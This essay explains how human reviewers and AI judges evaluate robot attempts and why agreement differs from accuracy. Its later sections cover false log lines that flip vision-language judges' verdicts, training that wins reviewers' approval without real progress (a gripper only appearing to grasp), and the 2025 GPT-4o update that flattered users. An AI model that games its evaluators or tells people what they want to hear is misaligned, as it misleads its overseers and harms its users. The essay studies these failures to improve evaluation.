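Most programmes deal with ordinary slips by asking several people. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

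0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

Three fairly unreliable people therefore reach 89.6% accuracy together, five reach 94%, and 11 reach almost 99%. This explains much of the appeal of crowdsourcing. Research on language tasks since 2008 has found that combined answers from non-experts can match those of experts.

The calculation assumes that reviewers make errors independently. Suppose that 15% of the videos mislead everyone in the same way, perhaps because a mug balanced on the edge looks properly seated from the only camera. The majority will get all of those wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 85%, however many reviewers there are. For each reviewer to be right 80% of the time overall, they must be right on about 94% of the other videos. A majority of three then reaches 84.1% accuracy overall, and adding more reviewers would raise that by less than one percentage point.

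Majority voting can even make things worse when a danger is hard to spot. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing that the arm passed too close to a child's hand, a majority of three will notice it only 35% of the time, because at least two people have to see it. If the programme instead escalates any video that a single reviewer flags, it catches 78% of such cases. It also produces more false alarms. Reviewers who each wrongly flag 5% of safe videos would together send about 14% of them for a second look. For rare accidents the extra reviews are usually worthwhile, but a programme that keeps only the majority's answer loses the flag when just one reviewer notices the danger.

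### Agreement beyond chance

Like peer prediction, kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed it in 1960:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two honest reviewers in the peer-prediction example, who were each right 90% of the time, agreed on 82% of the videos. Their chance agreement, between answers to unrelated videos, was about 76% when 5% of the attempts were bad, so

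κ = (0.82 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.25.

| Share of bad attempts | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |
| One in 20 | 82% | 76% | 0.25 |
| One in 1,000 | 82% | 81.9% | 0.007 |

The reviewers are equally good in all three rows. Kappa falls because almost every "bad" verdict is a false alarm when failures are rare, and two reviewers' false alarms rarely fall on the same case. A low kappa is therefore a sign that the individual labels are of little use, but it is a poor reason to dismiss a reviewer.

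Some programmes discard reviewers' answers until agreement reaches a chosen score. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) collected common-sense judgments about how long things last, with five crowd workers answering each item. The researchers admitted only workers with approval rates above 95% and required at least five seconds per task. They then estimated each worker's competence, filtered out unreliable answers and recalculated agreement, repeating this until Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle more than two reviewers, reached 0.6.

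This is a sensible way to remove people who click at random. But once a programme has removed the reviewers who disagree, agreement among the rest is no longer independent evidence that their answers are right. In a batch of mug videos, the procedure might also remove the only reviewer who kept noticing the mugs on the edge.

### Estimating errors and answers together

A majority vote counts every reviewer equally. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a better method in 1979, for combining doctors' assessments of the same patients. It allows each reviewer to have their own error rates, and it can estimate them without a single known answer. For the mug videos, it works like this:

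1. Take the majority verdict on each video as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate how often each reviewer flags the provisional failures, and how often they flag the provisional successes.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each video shows a failure.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that 10% of attempts fail and that the method has arrived at the following rates. Reviewer A flags 90% of failures and 2% of successes. Reviewers B and C each flag 50% of failures and 10% of successes. On one video, A says "failure" while B and C say "fine". The two explanations have these weights:

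failure: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0225

success: 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0146

The probability of a failure is 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0146), or about 61%, so the method gives A's answer rather than the majority's. B and C each miss half of all failures, so their "fine" is weak evidence, while A rarely raises a false alarm.

The accuracy of the *Dawid–Skene model* depends on its main assumption, that reviewers make their mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. If B and C both judge mugs by a useless cue such as colour, they will agree with each other far more often than with A, and the model may rate them as reliable and A as careless. The model also needs examples of failures to estimate how well each reviewer notices them. If one attempt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who watches 300 videos will probably never see a dangerous one, and the estimate of how often they catch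 dangers will be mostly guesswork. Including known failures among the check items helps with both problems, because the estimates then rest partly on evidence other than the reviewers' opinions.

### Reviewers who let an AI model answer

A programme also loses independence when its reviewers hand the work to an AI model without saying so. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers that came from language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed them, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed them. Nine of the 155 respondents reported using AI for parts of the survey itself.

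These figures count researchers who saw the problem at least once, so they don't measure the share of workers who do it. Velutharambath and colleagues cite two earlier studies that do. One estimated that 30% to 40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text, and in the other, 34% of Prolific participants reported using them for open-ended questions.

The survey concludes that nobody can yet reliably separate human answers from AI-assisted ones. The researchers who had noticed AI answers mostly relied on writing style or suspiciously fast completion. An attention check that states the right label does not catch AI use, because a language model can read the instruction too. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* therefore added other safeguards. It told participants not to use AI, blocked known browser agents (AI programs that can operate a web page) and flagged anybody who selected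 and copied the text of a post. Such measures mainly make AI less convenient to use, and a warning may give participants the idea of using it.

All of this evidence concerns written text. No one knows how many people let an AI model choose between two robot videos. This would be harder to detect, because a click on "left" leaves no writing style to examine. It may be limited for now because copying a video takes more effort than copying a paragraph.

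Suppose two of three reviewers secretly use the same AI model, which is right 80% of the time. They always agree, so the majority verdict is always the model's, and accuracy is 80% instead of the 89.6% expected from three independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time. Kappa goes up, and Dawid–Skene will probably rate the two cheats as the best reviewers. Asking for written reasons makes honest workers watch the videos, but the reasons prove little if a model writes them too.

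To guard against AI-written answers, a programme could use check items that careful people get right and current AI models get wrong, though it would have to replace them as the models improve. It could also employ fewer reviewers and choose people whom somebody knows. Punishing reviewers for their prose style seems a bad idea while style is such an unreliable sign of AI use. More than a third of the researchers who had noticed AI answers rejected submissions, and some of the workers they rejected may simply write fluently.

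### Unclear rules and unclear records

Careful people also disagree, and where they disagree is predictable. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave 165 American crowd workers text-labelling tasks from 14 published papers. They disagreed more on ambiguous texts, whether the researchers identified those texts by disagreement among AI models or among other people. Ambiguity was not the only cause, because the crowd workers' agreement with the other human coders was lower on clear tasks as well as unclear ones.

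A programme can fix an unclear rule by collecting the cases on which careful reviewers disagree, asking why they chose as they did, and rewriting the instructions. New reviewers should then judge the same cases. If they agree more, the rule was the problem. If reviewers say they can't see the gripper, the programme needs another camera or the force readings, because rewording the question will only teach them to guess alike. Reviewers of robot videos also agree less on longer clips.

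*R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a project from the robot company Sharpa and several Chinese universities, ranks robot policies by comparing videos of them in simulation. To check an AI judge against human judgements, the researchers asked three people to compare 200 pairs of videos from a standard simulated benchmark and another 200 from a simulator matched to Sharpa's own robot. The annotators didn't know which policy was which, and they had to choose a winner in each pair.

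All three annotators chose the same video in 78.5% of the benchmark pairs and 80% of the others. If they had chosen at random, they would have been unanimous 25% of the time. Any two annotators therefore agreed on about 86% of pairs, a kappa of roughly 0.7. A third of the pairs showed one success and one failure, where the choice ought to be easy. If the annotators never disagreed on those, they were unanimous on only about 68% to 70% of the pairs in which both robots succeeded or both failed.

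The instructions probably caused some of those splits. They listed smoothness, continuity, task completion and control of force, but didn't rank them. If one arm moves smoothly and drops the mug at the end, while the other moves jerkily towards the rack and drops the mug sooner, a conscientious annotator could choose either. Annotators could not answer "about equal", so the results don't distinguish a near tie from a clear win. They also had to judge force from video alone.

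In *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), ten experts scored videos of real robot arms from 1 to 10. In ambiguous cases, they had to consider first whether the robot had completed the task, then adjust the score for smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency. On average, each expert's ranking of the attempts had a correlation of 0.91 with the consensus of the other nine, where 1 would mean identical order.

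These reviewers had a task that was easier to agree on than the one at Sharpa, so their agreement does not show that the priority rule made them better. They scored a varied set of attempts, more than a third of them failures, while the Sharpa reviewers chose between two similar ones. The experts also received the result of each attempt along with the video. Success or failure alone had a correlation of 0.53 with their average scores, so part of their agreement came from this shared information.

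### Why agreement is not accuracy

The 78.5% unanimity in R2S-Eval is compatible with very different levels of accuracy. Assume that every pair has a right answer, and that the three annotators are equally good and make independent mistakes. If each is right with probability a, they are unanimous with probability

a³ + (1 − a)³.

If three annotators make errors independently and are unanimous on 78.5% of pairs, each is right about 92% of the time and the majority is right 98% of the time. Suppose instead that 15% of the pairs mislead all three in the same way, so that they agree on the wrong answer. To be unanimous on 78.5% of all pairs, each must then be right on about 91% of the remaining pairs, and the majority is right only 83% of the time overall. Nobody could tell from the annotators' answers alone which of the two situations they were in.

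| | Unanimous | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes independent | 78.5% | 98% |
| 15% of pairs mislead everyone | 78.5% | 83% |

Adding more experts doesn't remove the difficulty. Liu and colleagues report a reliability of 0.88 for a single expert's score and 0.99 for the average of all ten, so another ten similar experts would produce almost the same averages. But all ten watched the same videos, and if an arm squeezed a cup nearly to breaking point without any visible sign, the reliability of the average would still be 0.99. The researchers treat visible collisions as evidence about quality and warn against reading the scores as a safety certificate.

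Testing whether reviewers are right requires evidence they didn't have. An engineer can inspect the mug for cracks, read the force log or check whether the rack holds the mug overnight. Even a few dozen such checks are a better test of reviewers' accuracy than another thousand reviews of the same video.

### When reviewers want different things

Some disputes cannot be settled by inspection. The best-known attempt to put such a question to the public is the *Moral Machine*, a website that researchers at the MIT Media Lab opened in 2016. Visitors saw a driverless car with failed brakes and chose, for example, whether the passengers or the pedestrians should die, or an old man or a child. In 2018, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published the results in *Nature*, based on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

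Worldwide, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than older ones. But these preferences varied in strength, and the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Indonesia. The differences between countries remained even though averaging 40 million decisions had nearly eliminated the effect of random slips.

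Critics of the experiment point out that its participants were self-selected and that many were young, educated men, as the researchers acknowledged. The scenarios also told people exactly who would die, whereas a real car faces uncertain outcomes and should usually brake. Finally, people had to choose which side to spare. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people say that the car should treat both sides equally, and most preferred this to choosing by characteristics such as sex or social status. The forced choice had made people look more willing to discriminate than they were. Reviewers of robot videos who can't answer "equal" may likewise appear to have preferences they don't hold.

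The most fundamental objection is that a preference may be popular and still be wrong to build into a machine. In 2017 a German government ethics commission ruled that cars must not distinguish between people by age or sex in unavoidable accidents. The worldwide preference for sparing the young contradicts that rule, and counting more votes can't show which is right.

Ordinary safety ratings differ between people too. *DICES* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by more than 100 people. It includes every rating, along with the rater's age, sex and ethnic group. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues collected similar ratings of AI-generated images for a 2025 dataset called *DIVE*, and found significant differences between demographic groups in what they considered harmful, though the size of the differences depended on the image. A company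 that hires its reviewers from one country or one age group is therefore choosing whose values its ratings reflect, even if it doesn't mean to.

A formula can also hide experts' value judgements. Eval-Actions builds a score from measured smoothness, collisions, completion and time. With hand-set weights, the score had a correlation of 0.78 with the experts' scores. Tuning the weights to match experts' rankings raised the correlation to 0.90. The tuned score looks like a purely physical measurement, but its weights reflect a panel's view of how much worse a collision is than a jerky movement.

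### Averaging, reporting the spread and escalating

The case for averaging is that a machine usually has to do one thing, such as move at a single speed, and an average gives every reviewer the same influence. In 2018 Noothigattu and colleagues used the Moral Machine answers of 1.3 million people to build a system that learns a model of each voter and then, in a new dilemma, uses those models to pick the option the voters would collectively favour. Something like this is reasonable for matters of taste that every user has to share, such as how fast a café robot should work.

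An average can hide the people with most at stake, however. Suppose 100 reviewers watch the arm swing a mug past a child, and only 20 of them live with small children:

| Reviewers | Number | Call it unsafe | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without small children | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| With small children | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All | 100 | 16 | 16% |

A majority vote records this movement as safe. Reporting the spread of ratings shows that most of the parents objected, which anybody who sells robots to families needs to know. The parents may care more about the risk, or they may know something about how suddenly toddlers move. The programme should collect raters' reasons along with their ratings, because only the reasons can show which explanation is right.

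Reporting the spread takes many reviewers and a lot of their time. With 20 parents, the 60% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, and dividing them further by age or country would leave groups too small for useful estimates. Having 100 people watch each of the 300 selected mug videos would take 333 hours. It makes more sense to start with three or five reviewers and recruit a large, varied panel only for the videos they disagree on. Engineers also can't tell from the spread what to build.

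When a wrong decision could injure someone, the person who makes it should be accountable. A programme can send such cases to a named safety engineer who has the full record, must give written reasons and can stop a release. Some of the cases are questions of law rather than value. For example, the law determines whether a car may pass a stopped school bus, regardless of how many drivers do it.

Experts have blind spots too, particularly if they share an employer and training. An engineer who overrules 60% of the parents should explain why in terms the parents can check. There is no need to escalate a dispute that the machine can avoid. For example, the household should decide which way up a mug stands, and a setting in the robot's app would settle that better than a panel would.

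### A learner that tolerates mistakes

All the methods so far try to improve people's answers before the machine learns from them. Researchers at MIT and the University of Washington instead gave the answers a role in which errors do less harm. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, call their method Human Guided Exploration, or HuGE. Somebody first specifies a goal, such as a mug on the rack, and the robot then learns in a loop:

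1. The robot tries things and records every situation it reaches.
2. People look at two of these situations and say which is closer to the goal.
3. A network learns from their answers to score how close any situation is, using the same formula that fits a reward model to pairs of clips.
4. The robot picks a situation with a high score, returns to it and tries random movements from there.
5. Training treats each situation that the robot reached as though it had been the goal. A recording in which the mug ends up beside the sink becomes a lesson in putting a mug beside the sink.

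People's answers affect only where the robot explores. In step 5, the policy learns from what happened, so a wrong answer can waste time but can't teach the robot that a mug beside the sink is on the rack.

The robot also doesn't always pick the highest score. If f is the score of a situation, its chance of selection is proportional to

e^(α × f),

where α sets how far to trust the scores. Suppose reviewers' mistakes give a dead end a score of 2 and a useful position a score of 1. A policy that simply maximised the score would head for the dead end every time. With α at 1, HuGE explores from the dead end 73% of the time and from the useful position 27% of the time, so it still makes progress, only more slowly. With α at 3, the useful position's share falls to 5%.

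In six simulated tasks with computer-generated answers, HuGE did better than a method that optimised a reward model learned from comparisons. When the researchers added errors to the answers in a four-room maze, the robot still learned to reach the goal, but took longer.

They then collected 2,678 comparisons over the internet from 109 real people in 13 countries, for a simulated arm that had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. Most people spent under two minutes on it. The arm learned the whole sequence, and learned it better than with the computer-generated answers or with 1,670 comparisons from four people. The larger crowd also gave more answers, so its variety may not explain the improvement. These people were unpaid volunteers who knew the researchers' collaborators and had no financial reason to rush, so they were an easier test of the method than the crowd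 workers whom other projects had to discard. On a real robot, HuGE learned to pick up and place objects and to draw a letter U, but a single person gave all the answers for each task.

HuGE still needed a person or mechanism to reset the scene after each attempt. Without resets, it often selected a situation that the robot couldn't reach from where it was, and the robot got stuck. In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) added a second network that estimates whether the robot has made similar journeys before, and used it to rule out situations the robot probably couldn't reach. The robot also practises returning to the start, which replaces the reset.

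This version learned on real robots from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A small wheeled robot learned to cross a living room using 453 comparisons made by 40 people over eight hours. An arm learned to push a bowl using 200 comparisons made by 22 people in one hour. Both started with about ten human demonstrations. Balsells and colleagues list safety first among the method's limitations, because a robot exploring a real room by itself can do serious damage before it has learned anything.

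This kind of tolerance covers mistakes about how to reach a goal. It doesn't help when people disagree about the goal itself, because somebody has to choose the goal before the robot starts. It also gives reviewers no way to object to how the robot got there. If the arm swings a mug over a child's head and then sets it down on the rack, step 5 stores the whole movement as a good example of reaching the rack.

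## Automated judges in place of human reviewers

An *automated judge* is an AI model that scores a robot's attempt in place of a person. It can usually read both images and text. To judge the mug-racking arm, software sends the model still frames from the video, the arm's instruction and a rubric, for example that the mug must stand in a slot and the gripper must have let go. The software prompts the model to answer "success" or "failure" with a one-sentence reason. Some models take the whole video instead of frames.

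Organisations want automated judges because human trials are slow. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, say researchers typically compare policies on only 20 to 30 real attempts, too few to tell with confidence which is better. If one policy succeeds in 15 of 25 attempts and another in 20 of 25, the gap is 20 percentage points, but its margin of error is about 25 points.

An automated judge saves people from watching the robot's attempts, but somebody still has to run the robot, reset the scene and supervise. Replacing the real attempts with generated video saves more of this work. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used a network to generate videos from the first camera image and the movements that six policies had made in 90 sessions each. GPT-5 judged the videos, and the resulting success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. This is good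 evidence that the method can rank policies, but the correlation would be the same if the judge overstated every policy's success rate by the same amount. *SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) also tested policies in generated video and tried an AI model as the judge, but used trained people for its main results.

### Thirteen judges and fourteen sources

Most earlier tests of automated judges used recordings from a single project, so a high score could mean a good judge or easy recordings. FailBench combines 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them real and two simulated. Navasardyan and colleagues asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5. That average hides large differences between sources:

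| Source of the attempts | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC, with mistakes made on purpose | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| PhAIL, moving items between bins | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| RoboArena, tasks that reviewers invented | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| RH20T, robots under human control | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| REASSEMBLE, fitting small parts together | 0.60 | 0.58 |

A company would pick Gemini as its judge if it based the choice on the PhAIL recordings, but Gemma if it used RH20T. PhAIL contributed only 13 successes, so its figures are rough. Neither model is much use for judging assembly. After reading some of the errors, Navasardyan and colleagues concluded that the models usually detect when a robot moves the wrong object, but often fail to detect a grasp that slips or a gripper that closes on nothing. Human reviewers of robot video also find contact hard to judge.

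The models make different kinds of mistakes. On 30 kitchen attempts that had all failed, Gemini 3 Flash detected 12 failures, Gemma detected 22, and RoboReward-8B, a specialised model, detected none. RoboFAC-7B, another specialised model, detected all 30, but in a balanced set it also labelled 28 of 30 successes as failures. Its developers had reported 80.6% accuracy on a test in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well.

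Gemma's written reasoning shows how it missed failures. In one case the reasoning left open whether a toy was in a drawer or only at the opening, yet Gemma labelled the attempt a "success". In another, an apple fell before reaching a bowl, but Gemma wrote that it was clearly visible inside. These examples come from an informal reading of one model's errors, but if the tendency is general, such a judge would pass the mug balanced on the edge of the rack, the kind of case where the engineers most need an accurate verdict.

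Simple fixes helped only a little. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. Eleven models all got the same 59 attempts wrong, and the other two almost always answered "failure". Gemini's score rose from 0.773 to 0.797 when it was first made to pick out the part of the picture that decided the result, but this change made 160 correct verdicts wrong while correcting 223 others. All five models with extra training in failure detection scored below the general models they were built from.

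Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. Four of the sources had also recorded force or sound. The models didn't receive this data, which might settle some of the questions about contact.

### When the robot's log contradicts the video

A judge may also receive text from the robot's own software, which might, for example, wrongly record a successful grasp after the object has slipped. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, tested what happens when the log and the pictures disagree. They showed three models up to 12 frames from clips in which a robot was either making or losing progress, then added one line, supposedly from the robot's log, saying that the task was advancing. For comparison, they tried a neutral line about how the camera had recorded the frames.

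A model could have guessed many of the answers without following the movement, because 97 of the 120 clips that showed progress came from the start of an attempt, compared with three of the 120 that showed a loss. Zhao and Yang therefore also played the frames backwards. The table includes only clips of lost progress for which the model answered "losing" when the frames played forwards and "gaining" when they played backwards.

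| Judge | Clips | Flipped by the false claim | Flipped by the neutral line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 | 7 | 9.5 points |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 | 3 | 18.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 | 0 | 35.2 points |

On the 56 clips that all three models had judged correctly in both directions, the difference shrank to about two points for Gemini but was still 16 and 21 points for the other two.

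The researchers also looked for more persuasive lines. For each task, another model wrote eight claims that the task was complete, and the researchers kept the first one that changed the verdict, provided it worked again on a second try. These claims flipped 37 of 73 correct verdicts from Qwen, compared with seven for unrelated log lines chosen in the same way. The claims had no detectable effect on Gemini.

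A one-sentence warning that the log might be inaccurate removed most of the effect. With the warning, the false progress claim flipped only one of GPT-6.1 Sol's 91 verdicts, down from 32. But the warning also made true logs less helpful, eliminating the accuracy gain of about 12 points that Gemini got from a true log under the original prompt.

Zhao and Yang wrote the logs themselves and didn't measure how often real judges receive such text. Among the robot judges they cite, only the one in RobotArena ∞ receives any text beyond the instruction, and that text comes from the simulator. They sensibly advise withholding the log when the judge has to assess something visible, since this removes the problem and has no drawback.

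### The strongest case for automation

A judge's accuracy depends largely on how precise its criteria are. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 6,500 simulated rollouts of 65 household actions, such as closing a fridge. The simulator's rules, which use the exact positions of objects, matched human labels on only 69.09% of the rollouts. One rule accepted a mug lying on its side under a coffee machine because the mug was close enough to the dispenser. GPT-6.1 Sol, given the instruction and the final frames, matched the human labels on 86.12%.

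PROVE makes a model decide what success requires before it sees the result:

1. The model turns the instruction into a short list of conditions.
2. It corrects the list using pictures of the starting scene and the target object. For example, it drops a demand to close a cabinet that was already open.
3. An image generator draws one way that success could look, and the model uses the drawing to make the conditions more precise.
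4. The model checks the conditions against 18 real images, from three cameras at six moments in the last second. Any condition it can't confirm counts as a failure.

With the conditions from step 1 alone, agreement with the human labels was 82.52%. It rose to 87.89% after step 2 and 96.83% after step 3. Showing the drawing again during the final check lowered it to 90.42%, probably because the drawing shows only one of several acceptable results. The same procedure raised GPT-6.1 Sol's agreement to 96.88%, so the improvement came from the method more than from the choice of model.

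A second person who relabelled 1,000 random rollouts agreed with the original labels on 95.4% of them. PROVE's agreement was 96.83%, but this doesn't show that it judges better than a person, because the two figures cover different sets of rollouts and both measure agreement with one annotator, whose mistakes count as correct answers. If each annotator were wrong about 2.35% of rollouts, independently of the other, they would agree on 95.4%. PROVE would then be right 99.2% of the time if it shared none of the first annotator's mistakes, but only 94.5% of the time, less often than either person, if it shared all of them. It probably shares some, because PROVE and the annotator looked at largely the same final frames.

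PROVE's errors were also concentrated, with 157 of the 206 coming from five actions: switching on a kettle or a microwave, and closing a fridge, a dishwasher or a blender lid. Each action had 100 rollouts, so PROVE was wrong about 31% of the time on those five and 0.8% on the other 60. Its verdict on a kitchen robot that leaves the fridge slightly open would therefore be much less reliable than the overall figure suggests.

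Lyu and colleagues then ran four other policies from the same 6,500 starting positions. PROVE and the simulator's rules disagreed on 8,677 of the 26,000 rollouts. Annotators who saw neither verdict watched videos of those rollouts and agreed with PROVE in 95.42% of cases. PROVE's verdicts also moved one policy from second place to last in the ranking. These results are strong evidence that PROVE is better than the simulator's rules, but those rules are a weak baseline.

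The PROVE results all come from one simulator. Wan and colleagues warn that a judge's agreement rate applies only to the kind of rollout it was measured on. They describe a judge whose accuracy differed by eight points between real videos and generated ones of the same tasks. PROVE would need to be tested on physical robots before anyone relied on it there.

### Combining AI and human judgments

In a mixed design, the automated judge scores every attempt while people check a random sample and any disputed cases. The random sample corrects the overall success rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a method called prediction-powered inference, which counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0:

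corrected rate = the judge's success rate − the average of (judge's verdict − human verdict).

The judge's rate comes from the large set of attempts, and the average comes from the sample that people also judged. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses the same correction to combine a few real robot trials with many simulated ones.

Suppose the mug arm's true success rate is 80%. An automated judge misses 40% of the failures and marks 6% of the successes as failures, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the same as the best model in FailBench. Over 10,000 attempts, it reports a success rate of 83.2%. People then review another 500 random attempts and find that the judge overstates success by about 3.2 points, which brings the estimate back to 80%.

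But the corrected figure has a margin of error of 3.2 points, compared with 3.5 for the 500 human verdicts alone. The judge's 10,000 verdicts add only as much precision as about 100 more human verdicts would. A judge with PROVE's error rates would reduce the margin to 1.5 points, which would otherwise take about 2,700 human verdicts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refinement that gives a weak judge less weight. It also sets a minimum of 15 human labels, because with very few labels the correction can do worse than the human labels alone.

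Finding disputed cases requires a second opinion, from another model, a sensor or a simulator's rules. The PROVE audit suggests how many mistakes are missed when people review only those cases. People reviewed a third of the rollouts, all of them cases where PROVE and the simulator disagreed, and found 397 mistakes by PROVE. If PROVE was wrong as often as on the original 6,500 rollouts, it made about 820 mistakes. More than half would be among the 17,323 unaudited rollouts where PROVE and the simulator agreed. A random sample of 500 of those would contain about 12 mistakes, so random checks are essential.

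Neither part of the design catches an error that people and the model share. Suppose the gripper cracks 100 of 10,000 mugs without leaving a visible mark. The judge passes them all, as does a second model watching the same video. A random sample of 500 attempts would include about five cracked mugs, but the human reviewers pass those too. The formula then makes no correction, and the reported success rate stays one percentage point too high however many people watch.

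In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a trained classifier judged generated videos of a surgical robot, and its labels agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other. But compared with the real robot's results, the human labels overstated success by about 14 percentage points and the classifier's by about 15. The generated videos showed successes that the robot didn't achieve, which only trials on the real robot could reveal.

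Reviewers should therefore check the random sample against better evidence than the judge had, such as the mug itself or the force log. The programme has to choose the sampled attempts in advance, because nobody can inspect a mug after it has gone back into use.

Wan and colleagues report that policies that complete more tasks are consistently no safer in tests that check safety separately from success. A judge asked only about success can therefore pass dangerous attempts, and if those are rare, the random sample will probably contain none.

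### AI critics that help people look

An AI model can also help reviewers without replacing them, by pointing out possible faults for them to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones, so they helped mainly by rejecting false criticism.

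These figures are dated, because AI models have improved a great deal since 2024. The result may also not carry over to robots, because a reviewer can reread or run a piece of code but can't recover a contact that the camera missed. One of Gemma's comments in FailBench raised the right question, whether the toy was really in the drawer, and a person could have settled it by looking again. But Gemma's claim about the apple in the bowl could have misled a reviewer who trusted it. A robot critic is therefore more useful if it points to a moment and a place in the video than if it only gives a verdict.

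A critic's help can also make reviewers less careful with attempts where it finds no fault. Suppose 50 attempts are faulty and reviewers working alone notice 30 of them. A critic flags 40 of the faulty attempts, and reviewers confirm 36 of those. If they stay as alert as before, they also notice six of the other ten, for a total of 42. If they relax and notice only two, the total is 38. That is still better than 30, but they miss eight of the ten faults the critic overlooked, instead of four. Asking reviewers for their own verdict before they see the critique would help prevent this. It takes more time, so it makes most sense for attempts where a missed fault could hurt somebody.

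## What happens when systems are optimised for reviewers' approval

Reviewers who judge one version of a robot accurately may misjudge the next, because training on their approval changes what the robot does. This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Approval can be a fair guide to quality, but once developers train a system to win approval or use it to choose between systems, approval can rise even when quality does not.

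The argument needs five premises, and a programme can try to block each of them:

1. Reviewers approve of some actions that they would reject if they knew more. Better evidence, such as a second camera or a force log, makes these mistakes rarer.
2. The system can produce such actions. Engineers can forbid some of them, or keep the trained policy close to one whose behaviour reviewers already understand.
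3. Training or selection rewards approval, whatever earned it. Engineers can stop training early or give approval less weight.
4. Undeserved approval is easier to gain than real improvement. This depends on the task, and it is false where tricks are hard and progress is easy.
5. Nobody corrects the mistake in time. An audit can catch it, if the auditors have evidence that the reviewers lacked and the system isn't trained on their verdicts.

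Even if all five hold, quality doesn't have to fall. Suppose engineers build 20 versions of the mug-racking arm and keep the one that reviewers approve most often. The versions' true success rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and reviewers' mistakes add unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 4 points. Approval rates then have a standard deviation of 5 points (because 3² + 4² = 5²). If both follow a bell curve, the winner's approval rate will be about 9.3 points above average, but only 9/25 of that lead, or 3.4 points, will come from a higher true success rate. The chosen arm is still better than average, though its approval rate makes its lead look nearly three times as large as it is.

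Training searches far more widely than a choice among 20 versions, so it can find behaviour that raises reviewers' approval while lowering quality. For example, the simulated gripper only appeared to grasp its object.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

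OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, explained that OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, and that the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

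OpenAI also reported that each change had looked beneficial individually, but such changes can still produce a bad result when combined. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.3 points higher. If one new signal is added with a quarter of the weight, the frank answer still leads by 0.075 points (0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.3). If both are added with a quarter each, the flattering answer leads by 0.05 points (0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2).

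OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

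The trial on users was a poor check on training that used their ratings, because it also measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with preferences between answers and patterns of use. If users tended to reward flattery, that could affect both the training and the test. A larger trial would only have measured the same preference more precisely. The expert testers were the only people involved whose judgment didn't depend on whether an answer had pleased them as customers.

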